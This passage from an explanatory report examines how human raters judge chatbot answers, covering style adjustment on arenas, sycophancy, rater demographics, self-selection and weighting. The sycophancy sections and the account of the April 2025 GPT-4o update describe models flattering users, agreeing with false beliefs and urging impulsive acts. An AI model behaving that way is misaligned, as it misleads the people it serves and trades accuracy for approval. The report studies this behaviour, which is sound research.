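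If adjustment removed mainly bias, adjusted rankings should agree better with tests that have right answers. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For the 38 models that appeared in both, the rank correlation with the index was 0.717 for the unadjusted ranking, 0.703 after adjustment for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. The ranking adjusted for formatting also agreed slightly less well than the unadjusted one with each of six more specialised benchmarks. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own, and some comparisons involved only ten models. The data give no sign that adjustment helps a ranking track capability, but they do not show that it hurts either.

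Individual cases can make adjustment look more successful. On the arena's live leaderboard in July 2026, adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Anyone who already rates GPT-5.3 highly will find the adjusted list more believable, but that high opinion comes from other evaluations, and the researchers could not match either model to the index.

A capability benchmark is also an imperfect standard for a chatbot. Numbered steps help someone who wants a recipe, but they are unrelated to how well the model does mathematics. The pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues are closer to a proper test because the content within each pair is roughly the same. They show that layout itself affects how people vote, but not that people are wrong to take it into account. A preference for lists is a bias if the evaluation is meant to measure accuracy, but some of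 that preference belongs in the score if the aim is to measure how useful people find an answer. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings so readers can see how much a model's place depends on its style.

### How people rate flattery

Flattery is harder to define than length. Researchers call it sycophancy, a term they use for several different behaviours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false claims, taking the user's side in personal conflicts, supporting the user's politics and failing to question how the user frames a problem. A result about one of these may not hold for the others.

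In an early analysis of existing preference data, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities (described in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*).

There are two likely reasons for this. A rater may find agreement kinder and more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and prefer the answer that confirms it. The second reason depends on who the rater is. In arenas, and with the thumbs-up buttons of commercial chatbots, the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, so the rater shares any misconception in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this kind of feedback produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters, but they have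 not tested this.

In recent experiments, people consistently disliked being challenged, but the results differed on whether they wanted as much flattery as possible. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one using hypothetical situations and the other live conversations, people rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones.

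In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had about 1,000 people read accounts of conflicts at work or in private life, each with a response at one of five levels, from critical to effusively flattering. Trust and perceived competence were highest in the middle of the range, lower for criticism and lower still for heavy praise. This suggests that a model optimized only to please people would agree warmly but avoid effusive praise.

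*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth kept its usual behaviour. Each version first answered factual questions while a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the unchanged version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on their emails.

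People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the unchanged model, perhaps because that model already agreed with users often. These ratings do not show that people knowingly preferred false answers, because the factual test was separate and the policy questions had no agreed answer. With only about 50 users per task for each version, the experiment could also have missed a modest preference for extra flattery.

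In the 100 flattery pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time. The rewriting instructions had asked for agreement that was not over the top. The raters were also judging replies to opinions attributed to someone else, and praise for a stranger's opinion may have little appeal. That would fit the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

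### How training amplifies a slight preference

A small bias in raters can become a large one in a trained model. The idealised training process that Shapira and colleagues analyse multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly the training favours high rewards. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the untrained model agrees with it 30% of the time. Suppose also that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 55% of the time, and that the reward model reproduces this exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers then score higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the answers do not otherwise differ in reward, training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

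new odds = old odds × e^(0.2β)

The model agrees with the false belief 34% of the time when β = 1, 54% when β = 5, and 76% when β = 10. Adding raters with the same slight preference would not change these figures.

A majority of raters leaning towards agreement is not enough to produce this effect, because the average also depends on how strongly they lean. Suppose raters favour agreement by 55% to 45% in nine pairs out of ten, where the sycophancy is mild, but reject it by 90% to 10% in the tenth, where it is flagrant. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, and gentle training makes the model less sycophantic. The effect is small when the model is already almost certain to correct the user before training.

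Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Optimisation therefore strengthens whichever tendency the reward model has, which on most of these questions was to score corrections higher.

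### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The case of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows that feedback at very large scale does not protect against flattery. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model markedly more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began to withdraw the update within days.

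The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, such feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. The company also believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but neither post says how many of them gave ratings.

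Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it released the model because of the positive signals from users.

The case is only an illustration, because the update changed several things at once, including how the model used memories of earlier conversations. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. Sampling bias may have contributed too, since people who press feedback buttons may differ from those who never do.

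### Raters under strain

Raters may also share a bias because they work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that people who work under pressure on distressing material for long periods may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If so, their preferences would reflect how they felt at work as well as the quality of the answers.

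Their calculation shows why a large workforce would not solve the problem. If strained people supply a share f of the judgements, and strain raises their preference for a comforting answer by δ, the overall preference rises by f × δ. With 20% of judgements affected and a rise of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in favour of the comforting answer. Adding raters does not reduce this shift if f and δ stay the same, and it occurs even if raters do not influence each other. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

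Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as an untested hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators and people who label harmful material. It is unclear how often raters who compare chatbot answers work under similar conditions, or whether strain changes their choices. A direct test would follow the same raters over time and check whether they favour validating answers more as they see more distressing material. This test would require private records of who judged what and when. The researchers' proposed audit of public models could detect the predicted style of response, but many other things could have produced that style.

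### What helps where more raters do not

Controlled comparisons are the clearest way to find out whether a feature sways raters. An evaluator shows people two versions of an answer that differ only in that feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with padding. A few hundred of these judgements can reveal an effect that hundreds of thousands of ordinary votes leave unclear. Arenas could do this at scale by randomly adding or removing formatting before they display an answer, as Zilinskas and colleagues suggest. However, some features are hard to isolate. Making an answer more cautious, for example, often changes what it claims.

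Asking about each quality separately helps less than one might expect. An assertive tone led the crowd workers to miss errors even when they were answering a separate question about factual errors. Their general impression of a response also affected their answers to specific questions. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response to a different prompt. Raters rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in it, despite being instructed to judge facts regardless of the request.

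Separate questions direct attention to qualities that people might otherwise ignore. Raters who checked for specific errors before giving an overall score gave those errors more weight in the score than other raters did. A direct question can also detect flattery. Yu and Rau asked people whether an assistant was, for instance, "just telling me what I wanted to hear", and the ratings rose across the five levels of flattery, as intended. Four LLM judges that answered the same questions put the levels in the same order. After the failed update, OpenAI said it was adding evaluations of sycophancy to its release process. LLM judges are less reliable when asked only which answer is better. In pairs where people split evenly, three leading judges of early 2025 picked the more agreeable answer roughly 75–85% of the time.

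Checking factual claims is the best remedy for bias in judging them, but telling raters to check is not enough. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to use Wikipedia or Google, and paid £0.60 for each pair of responses. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two responses. The graduate students needed longer than that to recheck a single Chatbot Arena vote. An evaluator with a fixed budget may therefore learn more about accuracy from a small sample that people have time to check, or that specialists judge, than from a large number of quick votes. Checking cannot settle questions of tone or layout, because there is no fact to look up.

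Statistical adjustment is easy to apply to existing votes, but it can remove only what the analyst has measured, and confidence and subtle flattery are harder to measure than bold text. The Compar:IA results show that adjustment can change the order of a leaderboard without making it demonstrably better. Adjustment is most useful for testing how much a ranking depends on style, and the analyst should choose which features to adjust for before seeing which models gain.

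Developers can also correct the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave reward models extra training pairs in which the losing answer contained padding, jargon or another suspect feature. The models then chose padded answers about 15 percentage points less often, answers with jargon 26 points less often and vague answers 30 points less often, and they scored almost as well as before on a general test of reward models. The extra training did not bring the models closer to people's judgements on lists or flattery, where the models had started out no more biased than people.

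Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty to prevent training from increasing sycophancy. It lowers the reward for answers that agree with a false belief, so it requires a program that can recognise such agreement. This is easy when the answer says "you're right" but hard when it leaves a false premise unchallenged. A model in training may also learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

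## How far raters' backgrounds predict their judgements

If raters from one group share a bias, an evaluator can try to dilute it by recruiting people from other groups. Evaluators usually do this by filling quotas for country, race, age or gender, since those are easy to record. People often confuse the question of whether groups differ in their average judgement with the question of whether a person's group predicts that person's judgement.

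Suppose 55% of group A and 45% of group B would call a chatbot's answer unsafe. With 1,000 raters from each group, the ten-point gap is more than four standard errors wide, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The gap can also change the result of a majority vote, since a large panel from A would flag the answer and one from B would pass it.

In a pool with equal numbers from both groups, you would guess a rater's verdict correctly 50% of the time if you knew nothing about them, and 55% of the time if you knew their group. Group membership explains 0.05² / 0.25, or 1%, of the variance in the verdicts. The groups differ, but people within each group disagree almost as much as people in the whole pool do. Social scientists use the term "ecological fallacy" for the assumption that what is true of a group on average is true of its members.

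### Evidence that groups differ

*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, compared raters in the United States and India. About 40 people judged each of 990 conversations with a chatbot, answering 24 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply. The researchers ran the study twice, four months apart, and their main results come from the second round, which had 52 raters in India and 44 in the United States.

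The researchers report a difference in how much raters from the same country agreed with one another, not in how often they answered "unsafe". They coded each person's answers as a string of ones and zeros and measured the share of positions in which two people's strings differed. The average was 0.030 for two Americans and 0.064 for two Indians, or about one different answer in 24 for the Americans and just over two for the Indians. The raters came from two recruitment platforms, and Indians varied more than Americans on both. The gap between the platforms was about as wide as the gap between the countries, but it was not statistically significant.

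The wider spread in India could reflect a greater variety of opinion, more noise or both. Of the 19 people who took part in both rounds, 11 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, including one who did so 3,199 times.

Groups' average verdicts are easier to compare in DICES, the set of 350 conversations used in the earlier resampling experiments. In them, people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 raters in the United States, balancing them by race and age as far as they could. Every rater judged every conversation, so differences between groups can't be due to one group getting worse conversations. A reply counted as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing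 suspiciously fast, which left 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which the user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will wait. Of the Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. Because each group was small, the 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

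A later analysis combined DICES with the conversations from the US–India study, for a total of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. Race and gender had strong joint effects, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous raters were especially sensitive to how harmful a conversation was, but there were only ten of them. Dividing raters by several characteristics at once leaves few people in each group. If the 104 DICES raters were spread evenly over five racial groups, three age groups and two genders, each combination would contain three or four people.

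POPQUORN, the dataset from Pei and Jurgens's *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), has many more raters, but they judged text written by people. Its 1,484 raters were Americans whose mix of sex, age and race matched the country's. For one task, 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were, from 1 to 5. After adjustment for age, gender and education, Black raters scored the same comments 0.29 points higher than White raters did and 0.59 points higher than Hispanic raters did. People aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.49 points higher than those aged 25 to 29. The 0.02-point difference between men and women was not significant.

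The larger of these gaps would matter on a five-point scale, but the estimates are less certain than the published standard errors imply. Each person rated about 50 comments, and the analysis accounted for differences between comments but not for the habits of individual raters. If two ratings by the same person are correlated at only 0.1, the standard errors should be about 2.4 times as large, and some of the smaller gaps would no longer be statistically significant.

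The gaps are also hard to interpret. Black participants gave higher scores for offensiveness and, in a separate task, for the politeness of emails, so part of the difference may come from how people used the scale. On a third task, reading comprehension, people with graduate degrees scored about six percentage points higher than those who had finished only high school, so a gap between groups can come from skill as well as from values.

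The characteristics that matter also vary between datasets. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) examined Wikipedia comments that raters had marked as toxic or not. Women marked 16.4% as toxic and men 12.1%, a gap one would not expect from POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. The widest gap was between native English speakers, at 16.9%, and non-native speakers, at 11.8%. This gap could reflect how well raters understood the comments rather than how much they minded them.

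### What a background reveals about one person

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured the share of variation in ratings that people's backgrounds explain. They used ten datasets, including POPQUORN, and compared them with a survey about the 2012 US presidential election. The table gives some of their results as percentages of the total variance.

| Judgement | Rater's background | The text itself | Neither |
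|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | 1.4 | 44.0 | 54.6 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (POPQUORN) | 2.9 | 29.0 | 68.1 |
| Irony in short online texts | 9.1 | 19.8 | 71.1 |
| Toxicity of social media comments | 10.6 | 24.3 | 65.1 |
| Vote for president | 71.9 | – | 28.1 |

A rater's demographics therefore predict almost nothing about their offensiveness ratings, even though these ratings differ by up to about 0.6 points between groups. The 10.6% for toxicity was the highest figure in any of the ten datasets, and it includes people's attitudes and online behaviour as well as their demographics. The voting figure also includes attitudes and behaviour, so it overstates how well demographics alone predict a vote.

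These percentages somewhat understate the role of background. The last column contains noise, which no information about a rater could predict, so demographics must explain a larger share of the stable differences between people. The analysis also added up the effects of separate characteristics and ignored combinations like those Homan and colleagues found.

More detailed personal information can improve predictions of raters' judgements. In *iNews* (2025), people reported how strongly news posts affected them. The posts alone explained 13.1% of the variance, and adding an extensive set of personal details raised this to 28.6%. Knowing each rater's identity gave 31.7%, so even the long questionnaire missed some individual differences.

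Another way to test individual prediction is to train a model to predict each person's ratings and see whether demographics improve its predictions. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 5,002 American raters and 22,360 social media comments. Their basic model learned from about 22 ratings per person and had a separate component for each rater. A second version added components shared by raters of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third kept these components but assigned raters to groups at random, to test whether any improvement came from the demographics or just from a bigger model.

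Demographics made no significant difference to the model's predictions. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the basic model scored 62.2 for women's ratings, the demographic version 62.3 and the version with random groups 62.4. For men's ratings, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6.

This is weaker evidence against using demographics to predict ratings than it may seem, because the basic model already had examples of each person's ratings. Knowing someone's age may add little once you have seen 22 of their judgements. Liu and colleagues had suggested that group membership is most useful as a starting estimate, when an evaluator has few or no ratings from a person, but the 2023 experiment did not test that.

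*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, to predict raters' judgements on five datasets, including DICES and two of the POPQUORN tasks. For raters in the training data, including their age, gender, race and education made predictions on new texts a little more accurate, and including which individual was rating helped much more. For new raters, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

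The researchers then found that the small gain for familiar raters was largest for people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test set. There was no consistent gain for people with common combinations. The model had apparently used rare combinations to identify individual raters, and learned how those individuals rate rather than how people with those characteristics generally rate. All the raters were in the United States, so a rater's country might still predict more than these four characteristics did.

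Some later models do seem to gain from demographics. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a model that selects two or three of its specialised components according to the text and the rater's identity and demographics. For most groups, it had lower errors than rival systems on toxicity, offensiveness and doctor-patient communication. On DICES, their only dataset of chatbot conversations, a fine-tuned Llama model did better.

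But this model was also given the raters' identities, and between 40% and 92% of the raters in the test, depending on the dataset, had also appeared in training. The result suggests that demographics can help a model organise information about raters from its training data, but it does not show that demographics reveal much about the judgements of new raters.

Most of this research concerns toxicity and similar labels, but *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined preferences between model answers, using ratings of 29,347 responses by 1,396 people in 35 countries. People differed consistently in what they rewarded, especially in how much they liked long answers. Yet personal information, such as a person's stated priorities or their ratings in other conversations, improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model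 of general preferences improved them by 1.11 points. One reason is that the typical participant had only six conversations, too few to determine individual tastes. Specific requests were more informative than general priorities, since people who had asked for shorter answers also gave less weight to length in their ratings.

### When groups look alike

Some studies find almost no difference between groups even on average. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected more than 23,000 judgements from 550 raters. The raters read requests for advice and chose between two courses of action, such as admitting fear to an anxious team or hiding it. They did not compare model answers. For each of four traits, including empathy and assertiveness, the researchers calculated how often each group chose the action that expressed the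 trait.

The rates were similar across groups. American, English and other raters all chose the empathetic action 42% of the time. Men and women were within two points of each other on every trait. The largest gap between age groups was six points. People aged 18 to 34 favoured empathy in 47% of their choices, and those aged 45 to 54 did so in 41%.

These averages cover about 2,260 scenarios and could hide differences on particular ones. If young people favoured the empathetic action in 70% of choices about work and 30% of choices about family, and older people did the reverse, both groups would average 50%, provided the two subjects were equally common. Groups can divide sharply over one item, as they did over the lynching conversation in DICES. The 550 raters also came mainly from the United States and England, so the study provides little evidence about wider cultural differences.

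A small sample can also hide differences between groups. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), 57 people compared original model answers with versions revised to reduce risk. Location, language and experience had no statistically significant effect on the general preference for the revised versions. Yet native speakers of South Asian languages were 50% less likely than native English speakers to prefer them. A difference that large would be important if it were real, but 57 people are too few to establish whether it is.

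### The "Ghost Annotator" and the size of a group

Having many raters from a group does not guarantee that language models judge as that group does. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues tested this in *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), using four small models from Meta and Alibaba and comments written by people. The raters came from D3code, the dataset of offensiveness ratings from 21 countries.

For each label a person gave, the researchers calculated how badly it fitted the model's probabilities. The spread of these scores was that person's profile. They built the model's profile, the "ghost annotator", only from comments where the model chose a label that no human rater had chosen. They then ranked the raters by how closely their profiles resembled the model's and checked what share of each demographic group fell in the closest quarter. If background made no difference, every group's share would be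 about 25%.

Men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa were the largest of the ten groups examined, with 169 people. When the ghost profile came from any of three other datasets, only 21–22% of these men were in the quarter of people closest to it, the lowest share of any group. Women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania had the highest share, at 28–29%. Lai and colleagues conclude that recruiting more people from a group is not enough to align models with it, and suspect that the cause is the text the models were first trained on.

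The evidence for a gap is weak. A random set of 169 people would usually have between 18% and 32% in the closest quarter, and 21–22% falls within that range. The pattern also changed when the ghost profile came from D3code itself. The young African men then had the lowest share for two of the four models, but their share was above 25% for a third. The term "largest group" can also mislead, since 169 people are less than 4% of the dataset's 4,309 raters.

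Even if the gap is real, it is weak evidence against recruiting more widely. These models' training did not include the D3code ratings, so the number of raters from each group could not have affected the models' judgements. The result does give developers a reason to be cautious about replacing people with a language model, because the model may resemble some groups more than others. But it does not show how adding more raters from one group would change an average of human ratings, or a model trained on them.

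### When recruiting by category changes a result

For an average of human ratings, the effect is simple to calculate. Suppose a group makes up a share s of the pool and a share t of the target population, and its average rating is d higher than everyone else's. If the recruits from each group are typical of it, the pool's average differs from the target population's by

(s − t) × d

Recruiting raters by category matters when a group's share of the pool is badly wrong and the group judges the items differently from other raters. If its share is about right, or it judges the items much as others do, quotas change almost nothing.

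Black raters in POPQUORN scored offensiveness 0.29 points higher than White raters. If Black people make up 13% of a target population whose other members are White, leaving them out entirely lowers the average score by 0.13 × 0.29, or 0.04 points, a difference too small to detect in most evaluations.

On the lynching conversation, the same omission matters more. Based on the DICES percentages, 36% of an all-White pool would call the reply unsafe. That rises to 40% in a pool with 13% Black raters and 53% in a pool with equal numbers of Black and White raters, which reverses the majority verdict. An evaluator who wants to represent the general public would use the population's proportions, while one who wants to know how the reply affects the people it concerns might give Black raters more weight or report their verdict separately. An average over all 350 conversations would hide most of this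 effect, so differences between groups are worth checking by item or topic.

A gap between groups of raters, like a shared bias, can change a ranking of models only if it favours particular models. Some studies of model rankings have found such gaps between age groups. The same holds for gender and political views, which divided raters in a study of the United States and Germany.

Quotas for raters' backgrounds probably matter most where experience or local knowledge affects the judgement, as with slurs, religious customs or politeness in a particular language. They are less likely to matter when raters judge the layout of a recipe.

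All this holds only if the recruits are typical of their group, which quotas do not ensure. An evaluator can fill a quota and still recruit people of only one profession or social class. Indian raters recruited through one platform may differ from other Indians as much as from Americans. The platform did seem to matter in the US–India study, though the evidence was weak.

A few people also cannot show what their group thinks. In the example at the start, where 55% of one group and 45% of the other called an answer unsafe, an evaluator would need about 520 people from each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference on that answer. Groups whose answers vary more need more raters. The US–India study's distance measure is proportional to the variance of people's answers, so estimating the Indian average as precisely as the American one would take about 2.1 times as many raters (0.064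 / 0.030).

People also vary widely in many of their tastes in model answers. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that 46% of users dislike emoji, and that users differ most over links, emoji and tables. A pool can match the census on age, race and gender and still contain too many people who like emoji, especially if its members volunteered because they enjoy using chatbots. To guard against this, an evaluator can recruit each demographic group through several channels and ask raters about their chatbot use as well as their demographics.

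## What representative samples of raters change

An arena is open to anyone and has no quotas, so its ranking depends on who visits. More votes make the ranking more reliable, in the sense that a repeat would give nearly the same result, but they make it more representative only if they come from the kinds of people the site was missing. According to Arena's *FAQ*, however, "the more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes".

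In *$100M in eight months* (2026), Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors, and likened voting on the site to democracy. Unlike an election, Arena has no list of eligible voters to show who did not vote, and its users may vote as often as they like rather than once.

### Why a million votes can be worth 25

Suppose half of a billion chatbot users prefer model A and half prefer model B, but those who prefer A are one and a half times as likely to vote in an arena, perhaps because a taste for technical detail draws people both to the site and to A. If a million people vote, A appears to lead by about 60% to 40%. Ten million votes would show the same false lead if people who prefer A were still that much more likely to vote.

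The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out in 2018 exactly how such an error arises:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who respond, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity being measured, which is 0.5 when a population splits evenly between two options. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between responding and preferring A. In the example ρ is only 0.0063, but the square root is 31.6, so the error is 0.0063 × 31.6 × 0.5, or ten percentage points. A random sample of 25 people would typically be off by the same amount.

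The same thing happened in 2021 with surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, which researchers could check against official counts. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys of American adults. A survey of Facebook users had about 250,000 responses a week, one from the Census Bureau had about 75,000 per round, and a poll by Axios and Ipsos had about 1,000. By mid-May, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of people with a first dose by 17 percentage points, the Census survey by 14 and the Axios-Ipsos poll by 4.2. At one point the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people, although its published margin of error was too small to see on a graph.

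*balance* (2023), which describes software for correcting biased samples, distinguishes three kinds of survey error. Coverage error comes from people the survey could never reach, and non-response error comes from people who were invited but did not answer. Sampling error comes from chance in which people the survey drew. On an arena, people who have never heard of the site cause coverage error, and visitors who leave without voting cause non-response error. Only sampling error shrinks as votes accumulate, and a margin of error normally includes only that kind.

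A leaderboard might still be reliable despite these problems, because it needs only the order of the models. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) argues that large biased surveys can still reveal relative patterns. The Facebook survey's designers, replying in *Big data, big problems* (2021), likewise object that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. The vaccination data give this defence mixed support. In March 2021, the two big surveys' rankings of the states correlated only weakly with the official ranking, at 0.31 and 0.26. By May the rank correlations had risen to 0.78 and 0.74.

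Self-selection does not distort a ranking of models if people's reasons for visiting an arena are unrelated to which model they prefer. Nobody can check this directly, because there is no official count of the public's preferences between chatbots.

Adding voters can make a pool less typical of the public. The French government's arena has been popular in schools and universities, and Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a national digital skills programme. If many of them vote, the arena will have far more votes, but its voters will be younger. The site's operators acknowledge that self-selection affects their leaderboard and call its rankings indicative.

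### Weighting to a population

An evaluator who knows which groups the raters belong to can correct the mix by giving more weight to raters from underrepresented groups and less to those from overrepresented ones. For example, if 80% of the raters are young but only 40% of the target population is, each young rater would count for less.

| Age group | Share of raters | Share of population | Prefer model A | Weight of each rater |
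|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 40% | 65% | 0.5 |
| Older | 20% | 60% | 40% | 3 |

The weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the raters. Without weights, A's share of the votes is

0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 40% = 60%

and with them it is

0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 40% = 50%

so A's apparent lead disappears.

Weighting reduces precision because the result depends heavily on the few older raters. A thousand raters with these weights give an estimate about as precise as one from 500 people drawn at random from the population. The Census Bureau's vaccination survey needed such uneven weights that its 75,000 responses gave estimates only as precise as those from a random sample of roughly 16,000.

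A more serious problem is that weighting relies on the older raters being typical of older people. Suppose they are mostly retired programmers, and 40% of them prefer A but only 30% of older people in general do. The true figure is then 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 30% = 44%. Weighting has lowered the estimate from 60% to 50%, which is closer but still too high. If instead 70% of older people prefer A, the true figure is 68%, and weighting has moved the estimate further from it. Because each older rater counts six times as much as a young one, weighting magnifies the effect of any unusual preferences among the older raters.

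The vaccination surveys show that large errors can remain after weighting. The Census survey weighted its responses by race and education, among other things, and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and rural residence contributed, since both are related to vaccination and probably to who answers surveys. The Census survey could not weight by party because US census agencies are not allowed to ask about political preference.

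Careful recruitment did more than weighting. Ipsos invites people by post from a list of addresses and lends tablets to those who have no internet at home. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of that poll using only age and gender, as a rough match for the Facebook survey's weights, it overestimated vaccination by two points. The Facebook survey was 11 points too high at the time. (Being small was no guarantee of accuracy: of three other small or medium-sized online surveys, two also missed the official figure.)

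Weighting also cannot correct for a group with no raters, and it needs a record of who voted. The French arena requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers, so an analyst cannot weight its votes by age. Even perfect weights would not remove a bias that the whole population shares, such as a preference for bold text.

### HUMAINE: 23,404 raters in two countries

The most ambitious attempt to rank chatbots with a balanced pool of raters is HUMAINE, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. All three work for Prolific, which supplies paid research participants, so their employer would benefit from a finding that evaluators need carefully recruited raters. They have published their data and code, so others can check the analysis.

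The raters fell into 22 groups, or strata, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Both the American and British samples had three age bands and four ethnic groups, but the American sample had three political affiliations and the British had five. One person could belong to several groups, so a Hispanic Democrat aged 18 to 34 counted in three. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

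Participants picked their own topic, and the software sent each message they typed to two unnamed models. They had to exchange at least three messages before judging, and typically spent about 15 minutes on the task. They then chose a winner or a tie on four specific qualities and overall. A language model flagged careless input, and less than 1.6% of the sample had to leave after receiving three warnings.

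The researchers could have computed a separate ranking for each group, but these would have been very noisy. They used a hierarchical model instead, which estimates one general skill for every chatbot and a set of adjustments for each group. A rater's preference between models A and B depends on

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

where θ is a model's general skill and u is the sum of its adjustments for that rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The chance that A wins is

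e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

where a larger ν makes ties more common. Suppose A has a lead of 0.10 in general skill, and ν is 0.22, which gives about 10% ties. A rater whose group adjustments cancel out would choose A 50% of the time and B 41%. If an older rater's adjustments favour B by 0.26, η falls to −0.05, and the chances become 43% for A and 47% for B.

The analysis pulls each adjustment towards zero unless the data support a larger one. This method, called partial pooling, stops a few odd votes from giving a small group an unusual ranking. The researchers then averaged the adjustments, weighting each by its group's share of the population. They describe these shares as census data, but the shares for political groups must come from elsewhere, given the restriction on census agencies. Bradley and colleagues warn that there is no undisputed benchmark for partisanship.

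Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. It also led on all four specific qualities. DeepSeek's V3 came second, and many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

Age divided raters most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Older people also declared overall ties more often (12.5%, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group).

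### How much of a rank shift is chance

Two groups with identical tastes would still produce somewhat different rankings, because each group casts a limited number of votes. The study gives no figure for how large a shift chance alone would cause, so the 2.8-place shift is hard to interpret.

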